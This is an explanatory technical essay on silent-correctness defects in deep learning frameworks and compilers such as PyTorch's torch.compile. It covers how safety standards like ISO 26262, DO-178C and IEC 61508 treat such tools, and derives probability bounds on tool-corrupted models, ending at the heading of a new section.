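# Estimating Residual Silent-Defect Rates in Deep Learning Tools for Safety Arguments

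## What is a silent defect in a deep learning tool?

A silent defect is a fault in a deep learning tool's code that gives a wrong result without a crash, hang, warning or error message, so the user may not notice that the model is wrong. Many other faults in these tools stop the job with a crash or an error message. The tools include frameworks and compilers, all of which contain faults. A deep learning framework is a software library for defining, training and running neural networks, and the best known are PyTorch and TensorFlow. A deep learning compiler turns a network into faster code for particular hardware. Examples are XLA, TVM and torch.compile, which comes with PyTorch.

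This is awkward for anyone who has to write a safety argument, a documented case that a system is safe enough for a stated use, such as steering a car. They normally rely on tests of the trained model and an account of how engineers built it, and they assume that the underlying software computed correctly.

### From a model's definition to a running program

A neural network is a long chain of operations on tensors, which are arrays of numbers. *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2022) divides a framework into five levels. The top level contains the functions that a programmer calls to prepare data, stack layers, choose an optimizer or save the result. The second contains the code that builds a graph of the computation, in which each node is an operation and tensors flow along the edges. The third contains the operations themselves, such as convolutions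 and logarithms. The fourth contains general utilities, such as code for converting one number type to another, and the fifth contains the code that manages memory and devices.

In training, the framework runs the network forwards on some data and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. It then works backwards to find the gradient, which for each weight *w* is the rate *g* at which the loss changes as *w* changes. In the simplest scheme the optimizer then sets

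*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η × *g*

where η is the learning rate. A wrong *g* goes straight into the weight, and the next step starts from there. When training ends, the framework writes the weights to a file, and another program, often on another machine, loads them.

By default, PyTorch executes operations one at a time as the Python program reaches them, which its developers call eager mode. With torch.compile, the programmer marks a function for compilation. A PyTorch developer's blog (ezyang, 2025) describes this as just-in-time compilation, which starts when the program first calls the function and makes execution wait until it finishes. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages. TorchDynamo, the front end, reads the bytecode that Python produces from the program and extracts a graph of operations. TorchInductor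 optimises the graph, for example by fusing several operations into one, and writes new low-level code for the GPU or CPU. Other compilers turn that into machine code. No person wrote the program that finally runs, and probably no person has read it. Since torch.compile works in training as well as in deployment, a mistake in the generated code can alter the model's weights.

### Where a wrong result can enter

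An operator can return a wrong number for an unusual input, such as an empty tensor or a rare number format. The gradient code is largely separate from the forward code, so a network can compute its predictions correctly and still learn from wrong gradients. *Model only converges when wrapped in `torch.compile`*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, describes such a case. The wrong gradients came, without an error, from `torch.jit.script`, which belongs to TorchScript, the compiler that came before `torch.compile`. Adding the newer compiler made the model train. One participant suspected that this was because the newer compiler had begun to skip the older one.

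Silent defects can also occur when a tool saves and loads a model, if the loaded model differs from the saved one, or when it compiles a model. In *Debugging story*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, a compiled language model produced sensible text for a few tokens (word fragments) and then garbage. The developer ran the same model without TorchInductor, PyTorch's compiler backend, and got correct text, which traced the fault to TorchInductor.

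A defect can remain in a release for years without doing harm. It is activated when a job runs the faulty code under conditions that make it go wrong. Even then, the damage may be too small to matter, or later training may correct it. A model is corrupted if a tool defect changes its weights or outputs by more than the safety argument tolerates. A defect count is a poor guide to the number of corrupted models unless one also knows how often jobs activate the defects and what effect the activations have.

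*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a defect in a training run at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The run used about a thousand GPUs to train a model that handles images and text. The defect was a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two simultaneous steps finishes first. It was in a kernel (a small GPU program) that computes gradients for the embedding table, where the model stores a row of weights for each token, and only rare patterns of tokens activated it. At step 3,080 the loss still matched that of a correct run exactly. At step 3,081 it differed by about 0.00001, on a loss between 4 and 5. A few wrong gradient values on one GPU had gone into the weights, and the next forward pass carried the error to other GPUs. An alarm on the size of the gradient went off later, and expert developers then spent five days toggling options and swapping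 kernels without success.

### Why some defects remain

A residual defect is a defect still present in a released version after all the testing and fixing so far. Such defects are to be expected even in mature frameworks, which are large and change constantly. Several years ago, Chen and colleagues counted about 3.1 million lines of code in TensorFlow and 1.8 million in PyTorch. According to PyTorch's notes on the release after version 2.13, that release included 2,995 commits (recorded changes to the code) from 487 contributors. PyTorch's maintainers plainly expect silent defects. When they set out which late fixes they would accept for version 2.7.1, in June 2025, they put "silent correctness" first in the list of critical fixes, ahead of crashes.

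New code can also expose an existing fault. For PyTorch's *Nested Graph Breaks* (2026), a progress report on a change to the front end of torch.compile, developers ran 82 models with and without the change. Seventy-six passed the accuracy check both times and five failed both times. The other, an image model in training, passed without the change and failed with it. The developers attributed this failure to TorchInductor's code generation, not to the change. The most likely explanation is that the new front end produced a kind of graph that TorchInductor had not previously compiled for that model.

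Testing also selects for defects that are rarely activated. Suppose a framework contains 50 defects, each activated by one job in 100,000, and its developers run 10,000 tests that resemble real jobs and recognise every error they provoke. The probability that a given defect escapes all the tests is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 0.90. Around 45 of the 50 defects therefore remain, and together they affect about one job in 2,200. A tool can thus have a clean test record and still contain a fair number of defects. The numbers here are invented, and the assumption that the tests resemble real jobs is generous.

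The obvious remedy is more tests, which developers generate automatically with fuzzers, programs that produce many test inputs in search of defects. For a deep learning compiler, each input is typically a whole small network with random data to feed it. A crash is easy to detect, but detecting a silent defect requires an oracle, a rule that decides whether a test's result is right or wrong. This is harder because nobody knows in advance what a random network should output. Developers usually use differential testing instead, which runs the same computation on two implementations, for instance with and without the compiler, and flags any disagreement.

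Disagreement is normal because computers round, which makes the order of operations matter. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but gives 1 if the subtraction comes first. Optimisers routinely reorder sums, so an oracle needs a tolerance. Zhou and colleagues doubt that one tolerance can work everywhere. A difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in a network's raw output scores but indicate a serious bug in a loss. If the tolerance is too wide, small systematic errors go undetected, and if it is too narrow, developers get too many false alarms.

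The same difficulty arises in full training runs. PyTorch's *maximizing training throughput* reports that engineers at Meta and IBM had spent days debugging and fixing a mismatch between compiled and uncompiled training. To check the fix, they trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens in four variants, one without the compiler and three with it, and compared the loss and gradient-size curves. This comparison would catch a large error, but an error the size of ByteDance's at step 3,081 would be invisible on the curves.

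### What users have reported

*Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) was the first systematic study of silent defects in a framework. The team searched TensorFlow's public issue tracker for problems with Keras, its high-level programming interface, and collected 1,168 closed issues labelled "bug". Three reviewers read the issues independently and kept the 77 that the framework's developers had acknowledged, that could be reproduced, that did not stop the program, and that were eventually fixed. The reviewers sorted these into seven "impact scenarios" by their effect on the user's program.

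| Impact scenario | Bugs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 23 | 29.9% | Average loss ignores that the last batch of data is smaller |
| Wrong parameter setting | 16 | 20.8% | Optimizer ignores a change of learning rate |
| Wrong displayed message | 15 | 19.5% | Progress bar floods the screen |
| Wrong save/reload | 10 | 13.0% | Accuracy drops after the model is reloaded |
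| Wrong resulting shape | 6 | 7.8% | Framework reports a wrong output shape for a custom layer |
| Performance degradation | 4 | 5.2% | Repeated calls eat up memory |
| Wrong resulting structure | 3 | 3.9% | Model contains a duplicate layer |

They also gave each bug one of four impact levels. Level 1 affects only the user interface, level 2 the information the user receives about the model, level 3 the model's operation, and level 4 its results. Thirteen of the wrong-calculation bugs and six of the save-and-reload bugs reached level 4. In a survey, 103 developers generally agreed that such bugs have a significant impact.

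Silent bugs make up 77 of the 1,168 bugs in the sample, or 6.6%, but this is a poor estimate of their share among all framework bugs. The sample includes only bugs that a user noticed, traced to the framework rather than their own code, and reported. Those steps tend to fail for silent defects, so the true share could be a good deal higher. The levels also don't reliably show whether a model is corrupted. In the learning-rate example, a user set the rate to zero, so the weight should have stayed at about 0.90, but it fell to about 0.005. Tambon and colleagues put this at level 3, yet someone who had meant to freeze part of a safety-relevant network would surely call the result corrupted.

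Tambon and colleagues open with a save-and-reload bug. A user trained a tiny network on four data points with two possible labels and got an accuracy of 100% and a loss of zero. The user saved the model, immediately reloaded it and tested it on the same four points. Accuracy fell to 50%, which is what guessing would give, and no warning appeared. Tambon and colleagues attribute the drop to weights that changed on reloading, but the loss was still zero, which does not fit that explanation well. A loss of zero means that the network gave the correct label a probability of practically 1 for every point, so it cannot have been wrong on half of them. More likely, the model was intact and the reloaded program calculated the accuracy wrongly. This is hardly better for a safety argument, because a similar defect could make a bad model look good.

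A more recent and more expensive case is similarly uncertain. OLMo is a family of openly published language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Li and colleagues, whose testing tool found 23 new wrong-output bugs in PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, report that a defect in the compiler kept an OLMo model from converging in training and drastically reduced its performance. They cite a PyTorch issue titled "OLMo in-loop evals change with torch.compile() in 2.7.0". In-loop evals are tests that developers run on a model while it trains. Because the title mentions changed test scores but not convergence, it is unclear from the title whether the compiler damaged the model's weights or only the measurements. In either case, a widely used tool gave a serious language-model project wrong numbers without an error message.

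People notice a defect when a model will not converge or writes garbage after a few tokens. The troubling defects are missing from issue trackers because they leave a plausible model, one that trains smoothly and scores about as well as its makers hoped, perhaps a point or two lower than it would have scored with correct code. Nobody has the other model to compare it with, and if the makers do wonder about the missing point, they will reasonably check their data and their own code first. The damage may also be confined to a few rare tokens or an unusual kind of image, where it would hardly change an average score.

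Safety standards for other kinds of software already require evidence about a tool before anyone relies on its output, a process called tool qualification. For a deep learning framework or compiler, that evidence would have to cover undiscovered defects as well as known ones, which raises the question of whether the number of undiscovered defects can be estimated.

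## What do safety standards ask of software tools?

The main safety standards for cars, aircraft and industrial machinery require a judgement about the harm a tool's wrong output could do and, in most cases, about whether later work on the project would catch it. They do not require an estimate of how many defects the tool contains or how often it fails. ISO 26262, the standard for safety-related electronics in road vehicles, has the most explicit procedure, in clause 11 of part 8. The clause applies to compilers and code generators as well as modelling and test tools, according to *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)*, a guide from the software supplier itemis.

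### How ISO 26262 classifies a tool

Engineers first record the tool, its version and settings, and the tasks the project uses it for. Siemens, which sells chip-design software, points out that the class depends on the use as well as the tool. PyTorch could therefore fall into one class when it trains a network and another when it only prepares charts for a presentation.

The engineers then decide the tool impact (TI). A tool gets TI1 if they can argue that a malfunction could not introduce an error into a safety-related part of the car or hide an existing one, and TI2 otherwise. They also rate tool error detection (TD), which is their confidence that some measure will prevent the malfunction or detect the wrong output. The measure can be outside the tool, such as a later test, a review or a comparison with a second tool. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* defines TD1 as a high degree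 of confidence, TD2 as a medium degree, and TD3 as "all other cases".

Together these ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 (high) | TD2 (medium) | TD3 (other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 (no possible effect on safety) | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 (possible effect on safety) | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At TCL2 and TCL3 there are four methods:

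- increased confidence from use, which relies on the tool's history in earlier projects
- evaluation of the process by which the supplier developed the tool
- validation, which means testing the tool against requirements for its behaviour
- development of the tool according to a safety standard

The recommended method depends on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D for the most serious risks. At TCL3 the standard highly recommends the first two methods for ASIL A and B and the last two for C and D. At TCL2 it highly recommends the first two for A to C and the last two for D. Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance, Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1?* warns against treating TCL1 as the goal for every tool, since a project may use a TCL3 tool that it has qualified.

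PyTorch was not developed to a safety standard, and an evaluation of its development process would have to cover hundreds of contributors per release. Its users are left with validation, which needs an oracle, and the history of use.

### Classifying a training framework and a compiler

Suppose a carmaker trains a network to detect pedestrians for emergency braking and then compiles it for the car's computer. The training framework is TI2 even though it never leaves the data centre, because the weights it computes go into the car and a wrong gradient can change them.

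Its TD rating is harder. One engineer might argue for TD1 because the team will test the finished network on 5,000 pedestrians it has not seen, and any serious damage to the weights will show up in the score. The framework is then TCL1, and nobody has to produce any evidence about it. That argument works well for a defect that halves the network's accuracy. But suppose a defect makes the network miss pedestrians only in a rare kind of image, which accounts for one pedestrian in 5,000. The probability that the test contains at least one of them is

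1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.63

Even then the team will probably not notice. A network that misses 2% of pedestrians already misses about 100 of the 5,000, so one more miss will not stand out. For this defect TD3 would be the accurate rating, and the framework would need qualification at the strictest level. The tool and the test are the same in both cases, and the engineer does not know which kind of defect remains.

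The test may also depend on the tool. In the Keras reload bug, the framework had probably miscalculated the accuracy of an intact model. If the same framework trains and scores the network, a high TD rating is justified only if there is some reason to think that one defect could not affect both training and scoring.

The compiler is also TI2, because its output runs in the car. The team can check it by running the compiled and uncompiled networks on the same inputs and comparing the results. Suppose a compiler defect causes a wrong result on one input in 10,000, and the comparison detects every wrong result among the inputs tested.

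| Inputs compared | Probability of detecting the defect |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 |
| 30,000 | 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 0.99995 |

Most people would call the last figure high and the first one low, but ISO 26262 does not define where medium becomes high. The figures also hold only for a defect of that frequency. If the compiler goes wrong on one input in a million, 100,000 comparisons have only about a 0.10 probability of detecting the defect. A TD1 rating for the compiler is therefore an implicit claim about how often its undiscovered defects produce wrong output.

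### Aircraft and industrial machinery

In aviation, developers can either qualify a tool or verify its output. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. A tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. *Securing Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning Aviation*, a paper from the US aerospace industry's association, AIA, says the purpose of qualification is to assure that the tool does the work as well as a human would. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out how to qualify a tool and has five qualification levels. The strictest applies to a tool whose unverified output goes into level A software, and the mildest to most tools that could miss an error but not introduce one.

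Aviation developers rarely qualify ordinary compilers. They test the compiled program against written requirements, and if the program passes, DO-178C accepts the compiler for that product. At level A, they must also account for any machine code they cannot trace to the source code.

This works less well for a trained network. With ordinary software, testers can check whether their tests exercise every branch of the program. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons of a network to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. No one can trace an individual weight to a requirement, either. In a joint report, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a developer of flight software, drew a similar contrast with compilers. According to Aviation Today's *Second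 EASA Joint Report Explains Key Elements* (2021), their view was that the whole training process influences the result, from the data and the framework to the specialised hardware.

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics in industry, classifies software tools by how they can affect the running program. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, cannot affect it. A T2 tool, such as a test program, can miss an error but cannot create one. A T3 tool produces output that contributes directly or indirectly to the running program. A model compiler is clearly T3, since the standard gives an optimising compiler as an example. A training framework should also be T3, because the running program computes with the weights the framework produces.

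Unlike in ISO 26262, confidence in later detection does not lower a tool's class in IEC 61508. According to AbsInt, which sells verification tools, T3 tools need a specification and evidence from use or validation that they meet it. For a deep learning framework, the specification would have to state how far each result may differ from the exact one, which is the tolerance problem again. Each new version also needs qualification, which is a heavy demand for a framework that changes as fast as PyTorch, although the user may rely partly on earlier evidence. If the evidence is unavailable, IEC 61508 requires effective measures to control failures that the tool's faults cause in the finished system, so detection can still serve as a fallback.

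### Standards for machine learning

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024 to adapt existing road-vehicle standards to AI. Clause 15, which is about five pages long, deals with confidence in development tools. One subclause covers AI development frameworks, and another covers the tools that support the rest of the AI safety lifecycle.

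The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 explains that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements to ensure an acceptably low residual risk, so each project has to construct its own assurance argument. A numerical limit on tool failures would not fit this approach well. Validas' *ISO/PAS 8800*, a guide from a company that qualifies tools, describes the principles of ISO 26262's clause 11 as directly applicable and counts machine learning frameworks among the relevant tools. On that reading, the verbal TD ratings apply unchanged to PyTorch. ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 itself as published but due for revision.

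The document does not cover tools that use AI, such as coding assistants. ISO 22440, a draft standard on functional safety and AI, may cover them separately. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, lists the draft's appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

The aviation counterpart is still a draft. EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and its American partner SAE are writing it jointly as ED-324/ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, now gives 31 December 2026. The first edition will be limited to uses up to level C and to models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards.

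The committee's slides and the account by Bezzecchi and colleagues focus on the model rather than on the tool that trained it. Developers verify that the trained model meets its requirements, and then that it keeps its performance when implemented on the aircraft. The US regulator, the FAA, wants even more focus on the model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report its concern that the draft emphasises development processes over evaluation of the deployed model.

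EASA has published its own guidance in a series of concept papers, which contain the most direct rule on training tools. Under objective LM-03, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, applicants must identify the hardware and software used for training, and must qualify them if they claim credit for them in the safety case. EASA prefers that applicants rely on the training environment as little as possible. Under LM-06, applicants must document any transformation between training and deployment, including compilation, and demonstrate that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. Applicants using machine learning therefore still have aviation's long-standing choice between qualifying a tool and verifying its output, but EASA clearly prefers verification. A third issue of the concept paper was out for comment in June 2026, according to ELISA.

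### Why hardware has failure rates and tools do not

DO-330, Clause 11 of ISO 26262 and the tool requirements of IEC 61508 set no numerical failure rate that a tool must meet. Numerical targets do exist for random hardware faults, which come from physical degradation, such as a memory cell wearing out, and occur at unpredictable times. Engineers can estimate a part's failure rate by observing many copies of it, then add up the rates of all the parts. One of the methods in ISO 26262 compares this total with a target, which for ASIL D is below 10^−8 dangerous failures per hour.

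Suppose the parts of a braking computer together produce 900 dangerous failures per billion hours, and built-in diagnostics catch 99% of them. The remaining nine amount to a rate of 9 × 10^−9 per hour, just inside the target. If the diagnostics catch only 90%, 90 remain, and the rate is nine times the target.

A systematic fault is a mistake in design or manufacture, so every copy has it. All software defects are systematic, including those in tools. According to IEC 61508, engineers can predict the rate of random hardware failures reasonably well but cannot accurately predict systematic failures, because the events that lead to them are too hard to foresee. The standards therefore control systematic faults by prescribing methods of specification, design, review and testing, with stricter requirements as the risk grows. *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university course text by Lundteigen,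 follows this division, covering the calculation of failure probabilities in one section and the requirements for work processes and tools in another. DO-178C explicitly warns that a software level does not imply a failure rate, so a safety assessment cannot use the level as it would use a hardware failure rate.

According to slides from SAE International and EUROCAE, the draft aviation standard still treats the deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified", while the hardware that supports it counts as random hardware. But the same slides equate safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. This approach therefore assigns an error rate to the model but not to the framework that produced its weights.

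The doctrine has a good case. A defect causes a failure whenever its conditions occur and never otherwise, so it has no rate of its own, and suppliers would probably invent a number if they were required to give one that nobody could measure. But the conditions occur with some frequency, so it makes sense to give such a fault a probability of failure per job, even though code never wears out. The race condition at ByteDance was a systematic fault, yet it needed rare tokens and unlucky timing, and anyone who watched enough training runs would have seen it occur in some fraction of them. This probability is much harder to estimate than the life of a memory cell.

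The TD rating is the weak point because ISO 26262 defines its levels only in words. Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification*, a supplier's document, describes tool error detection as a "likelihood", and Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* describes it as a probability, but the standard gives no figures for it. In the hardware part of the same standard, low, medium and high diagnostic coverage correspond to 60%, 90% and 99%. One assessor may rate a tool TD1 with 90% detection in mind, and another may do so with 99.9% in mind. At 90%, 100 times as many tool errors would go undetected as at 99.9%, but the tool needs no qualification in either case.

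A company also has a reason to prefer the optimistic rating, because it avoids the cost of qualification. An independent assessor can challenge the rating, but has little evidence to use if nobody has measured how often the checks catch errors. Engineers tend to base their confidence on the errors their checks have caught, but silent defects that got past those checks left no record.

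## Which probability would a safety argument have to state?

An engineer who wants to replace a verbal TD rating with a number must first decide what the number measures. The "defect rate" of a deep learning tool can mean at least four things. The table illustrates them with invented figures. A job is one run of the tool to train or compile a model, and an inference is one use of the finished model on one input.

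| Quantity | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Defects per version | 50 residual defects in a release | How often jobs activate them, and with what effect |
| Corrupted models per job | 1 job in 400 | How often a corrupted model gives a wrong output |
| Wrong outputs per inference | 1 image in 10,000 | What the car does with a wrong output |
| Harm per hour of operation | 1 injury in 100 million hours | How much of the harm comes from the tool |

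The same choice arises for other systems. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) recommends a failure rate over time for a system that constantly controls something dangerous, and a probability of failure on demand for one that acts only when needed, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor. For flight controls, it suggests counting per flight, since dangerous failures are most likely at take-off and landing. A training framework runs once per job and the weights are then fixed, so the job is its natural unit.

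### From defects to failures

Defect counts are the easiest figures to get but the least useful here. Li and colleagues collected 296 high-priority PyTorch reports from the year to April 2025, and 138 of them concerned torch.compile. Maintainers can use that count to decide where to look, but not to estimate the chance that a given compiled model is wrong, because it doesn't include the number of successful compilations.

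Defects also differ greatly in how often they cause failures. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 per year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. A release can therefore have 100 more defects than its predecessor and still be more reliable.

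The missing ingredient is the operational profile, the distribution of the models, inputs, settings and hardware with which people really use the tool. Musa (1999) defined it as the complete set of a system's functions with their probabilities, and gave a telephone service as an example, in which 15% of operations were fax calls. For a compiler, one entry might be an image network with 16-bit numbers on a particular GPU. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of job *x*, and *F*(*x*) is 1 when the tool corrupts the model in that job and 0 when it does not, then

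probability of a corrupted model per job = Σ *P*(*x*) × *F*(*x*)

with the sum taken over all possible jobs. Suppose a compiler defect corrupts every network compiled to process one image at a time in 16-bit arithmetic. In a research laboratory that might be one job in 10,000. At a carmaker, whose cameras deliver images one at a time, it might be every second job. The defect and the version are the same, but the probabilities differ by a factor of 5,000.

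Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, had a similar problem. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a defect in the XLA compiler for TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. An operation that picks out the most probable next tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (numbers of inputs processed together). A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the defect, and users began to get bad answers after Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround in August 2025. The removal raised the failure probability for Anthropic's jobs without changing the number of defects in XLA.

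The same postmortem describes a separate fault, unrelated to a compiler, that sent requests to the wrong servers. Its rate varies widely with the unit used to measure it. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to one model. About 30% of the people who used Anthropic's coding tool during the period had at least one message misrouted. On Google's cloud platform, it affected less than 0.0004% of requests.

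Converting a failure probability per inference into one per hour is no easier. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a network that is wrong on one image in 10,000 makes about 11 errors an hour. If the errors are scattered, the braking system may well tolerate them, because the images before and after each one are right. If all 11 come in a row while someone is crossing the road, the car may not brake. Salako and Zhao (2022) write in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that a sudden change in driving conditions can make such runs of errors very likely.

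### What is random about a fixed defect?

For a fixed version, configuration and model, a software defect is deterministic, so a given input either always triggers a failure or never does. This includes race conditions if timings and the program's internal state count as part of the input, as they do for Littlewood and Strigini (2000) in *Software Reliability and Dependability*. They argue that "systematic" describes how a fault causes a failure, and that the sequence of failures a user sees is still uncertain because nobody knows the remaining faults or all the future inputs.

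A probability of 0.0025 per job can describe a population of projects. If 10,000 comparable projects each trained a network with the same release, about 25 would have an undetected corrupted model. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) use this kind of reading in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, where they propose asking aviation certifiers how many of 100 systems that met certain objectives might ever fail from a particular cause.

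A single carmaker's network is already either corrupted or sound, so 0.0025 describes the engineers' uncertainty about which it is. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, think much of the uncertainty in dependability claims comes from such gaps in knowledge, and so expect expert judgement to keep a role in them. The engineers' probability matches the frequency in the population only while they know nothing that sets their project apart. If PyTorch's developers announce a gradient defect in an operation that the network uses, the carmaker's probability rises sharply, although the frequency in the population has not changed.

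### One model in every car

Aviation's usual limit for catastrophic failures is 10^−9 per hour. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper converts this to a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The calculation amounts to multiplying the hourly rate by about 100 million flying hours, which is reasonable if each hour carries a small, separate chance of failure.

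The carmaker trains a model once and copies it into every car, so a corrupted model affects the whole fleet. Suppose the probability that the model is corrupted is 0.0025, and that a corrupted model causes one serious accident per million hours. The average is then 2.5 × 10^−9 accidents per hour, a quarter of the ASIL D target for hardware faults. If 100,000 cars each drive 400 hours a year, the fleet covers 40 million hours a year, which gives an average of one accident every ten years. But the fleet would actually have either no accidents from this cause, with a probability of 99.75%, or about 40 every year until someone finds out why, with a probability of 0.25%.

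Rushby and colleagues have a formula for this situation. Leaving aside accidents with other causes, the probability that the fleet drives *n* hours without one is

0.9975 + 0.0025 × (1 − 0.000001)^*n*

The second term is practically zero after the first year, and the probability then stays at 0.9975 however long the cars drive. The hourly average still gives the right expected number of accidents, but it doesn't show that there will be either many accidents or none. A safety argument should therefore state the probability that a job delivers an undetected corrupted model separately from the rate of harm if it does.

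The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that a claim of dependability must be explicit to be useful, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. An explicit claim about a training framework might read, "For image networks trained with this version, these settings and this hardware, the probability that a training job delivers a corrupted model that passes the project's checks is below 0.001, with 95% confidence."

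### A bound from the defects

Take one job drawn from the operational profile and a tool with *N* residual defects. For defect *i*, let

- *a*ᵢ be the probability that the job activates it
- *m*ᵢ be the probability that the activation has a material effect, meaning that it corrupts the model
- *e*ᵢ be the probability that the corrupted model escapes every check before use

Each probability is conditional on the previous step, so defect *i* produces an undetected corrupted model with probability *a*ᵢ*m*ᵢ*e*ᵢ. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. Hence

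P(undetected corrupted model) ≤ Σ *a*ᵢ*m*ᵢ*e*ᵢ

with the sum running over all *N* defects. The defects need not be independent of each other. The bound can miss cases where two defects do material damage together but not alone, and an assessor would have to add such a pair to the sum as if it were another defect.

Suppose there are 50 defects, each activated by one job in 1,000. One activation in ten is material, and half the corrupted models escape the checks. Then

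50 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0025

or one job in 400. All of these inputs are illustrative, though engineers can get evidence about some of them by planting faults on purpose. The result is nearly exact if the defects affect different jobs. If the same unusual jobs activate all 50, the true probability could be as low as 0.00005.

Multiplying the average activation probability by the average escape probability can understate the sum. Suppose half of the defects are each activated by 19 jobs in 10,000 and escape the checks 90% of the time, while the other half are each activated by one job in 10,000 and escape 10% of the time. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.5, but the sum is now 0.0043. Residual defects that are activated more often probably do escape more often, because a defect that many jobs activate will survive in a mature tool only if checks rarely expose it.

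### A bound from a clean record

The sum requires a number of defects, which nobody has. One can instead start from jobs that went well. Let *p* be the probability that a job produces a corrupted model, before any checks. If *n* jobs are independent, the probability that none produces one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With any larger *p*, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. After *n* jobs without a failure, therefore,

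*p* ≤ 3/*n* at 95% confidence

For 100,000 jobs, the bound is 0.00003. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces figures from an informative annex of IEC 61508 that match this formula. Under the annex, pre-developed software at the second-strictest safety level needs 30,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence, which corresponds to a failure probability of 0.0001 per demand.

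*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that the 95% means software worse than the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests. It is easy to misread this as a 0.95 probability that *p* is below the bound. That claim requires a Bayesian calculation, which can be made deliberately conservative but must start from a prior belief.

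For silent defects the formula has a larger problem, because a job without a reported failure may still have failed. Let *q* be the noticing probability, the probability that someone recognises a corruption as a tool failure once it has happened. The record then stays clean with probability (1 − *pq*)^*n*, and the same steps give

*p* ≤ 3/(*qn*)

With 100,000 clean jobs, the bound is 0.00003 if *q* is 1 and 0.03 if *q* is 0.001. The second bound is the same as 100 clean jobs would give if every corruption came to light. At that value of *q*, a tool could corrupt 3,000 of the 100,000 models and still have a 5% chance that none of the corruptions would be noticed. These values of *q* are illustrative too, but the bound can be no more reliable than the evidence for *q*.

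Such a record can exclude little, as the 50 defects from the earlier example show. Before any checks, they corrupt 0.005 of all models, or about 500 in 100,000 jobs. If *q* is 0.001, the chance that nobody reports any of these 500 is about 0.61.

*q* can differ greatly from the share of corrupted models that checks catch. If a corrupted model gets a poor test score, and the team changes the learning rate and trains again, the team has stopped that model from reaching the road. But it has not recognised a tool failure, so no failure is recorded against the framework.

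The number of jobs can also overstate *n*. If 100,000 jobs are 1,000 scripts run 100 times each, most of the repeats add little evidence, because a deterministic defect that a script does not activate on its first run will not appear on its hundredth. Even if every defect were noticed, the bound would then be closer to 0.003 than to 0.00003. Short jobs are also weak evidence about long ones. At ByteDance, the defect occurred at step 3,081, so a run that stopped at step 3,000 would have counted as a success.

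Daniels and Tudor reject this kind of statistics for most software because, they say, the probability of success is not the same at each execution. Their example is a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by 28 February 2020, and failed the next day. The example shows that a clean record is no evidence about conditions that have not yet occurred, which is a reason to take the operational profile seriously rather than to do without probabilities. Their practical conditions are a bigger obstacle. The evidence applies only to the version tested, on the same hardware and with the same profile. After any change to the software, the evidence must be collected again unless someone can justify carrying the old evidence over, and that would be hard to justify for PyTorch.

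## Can bug discovery curves show how many defects remain?

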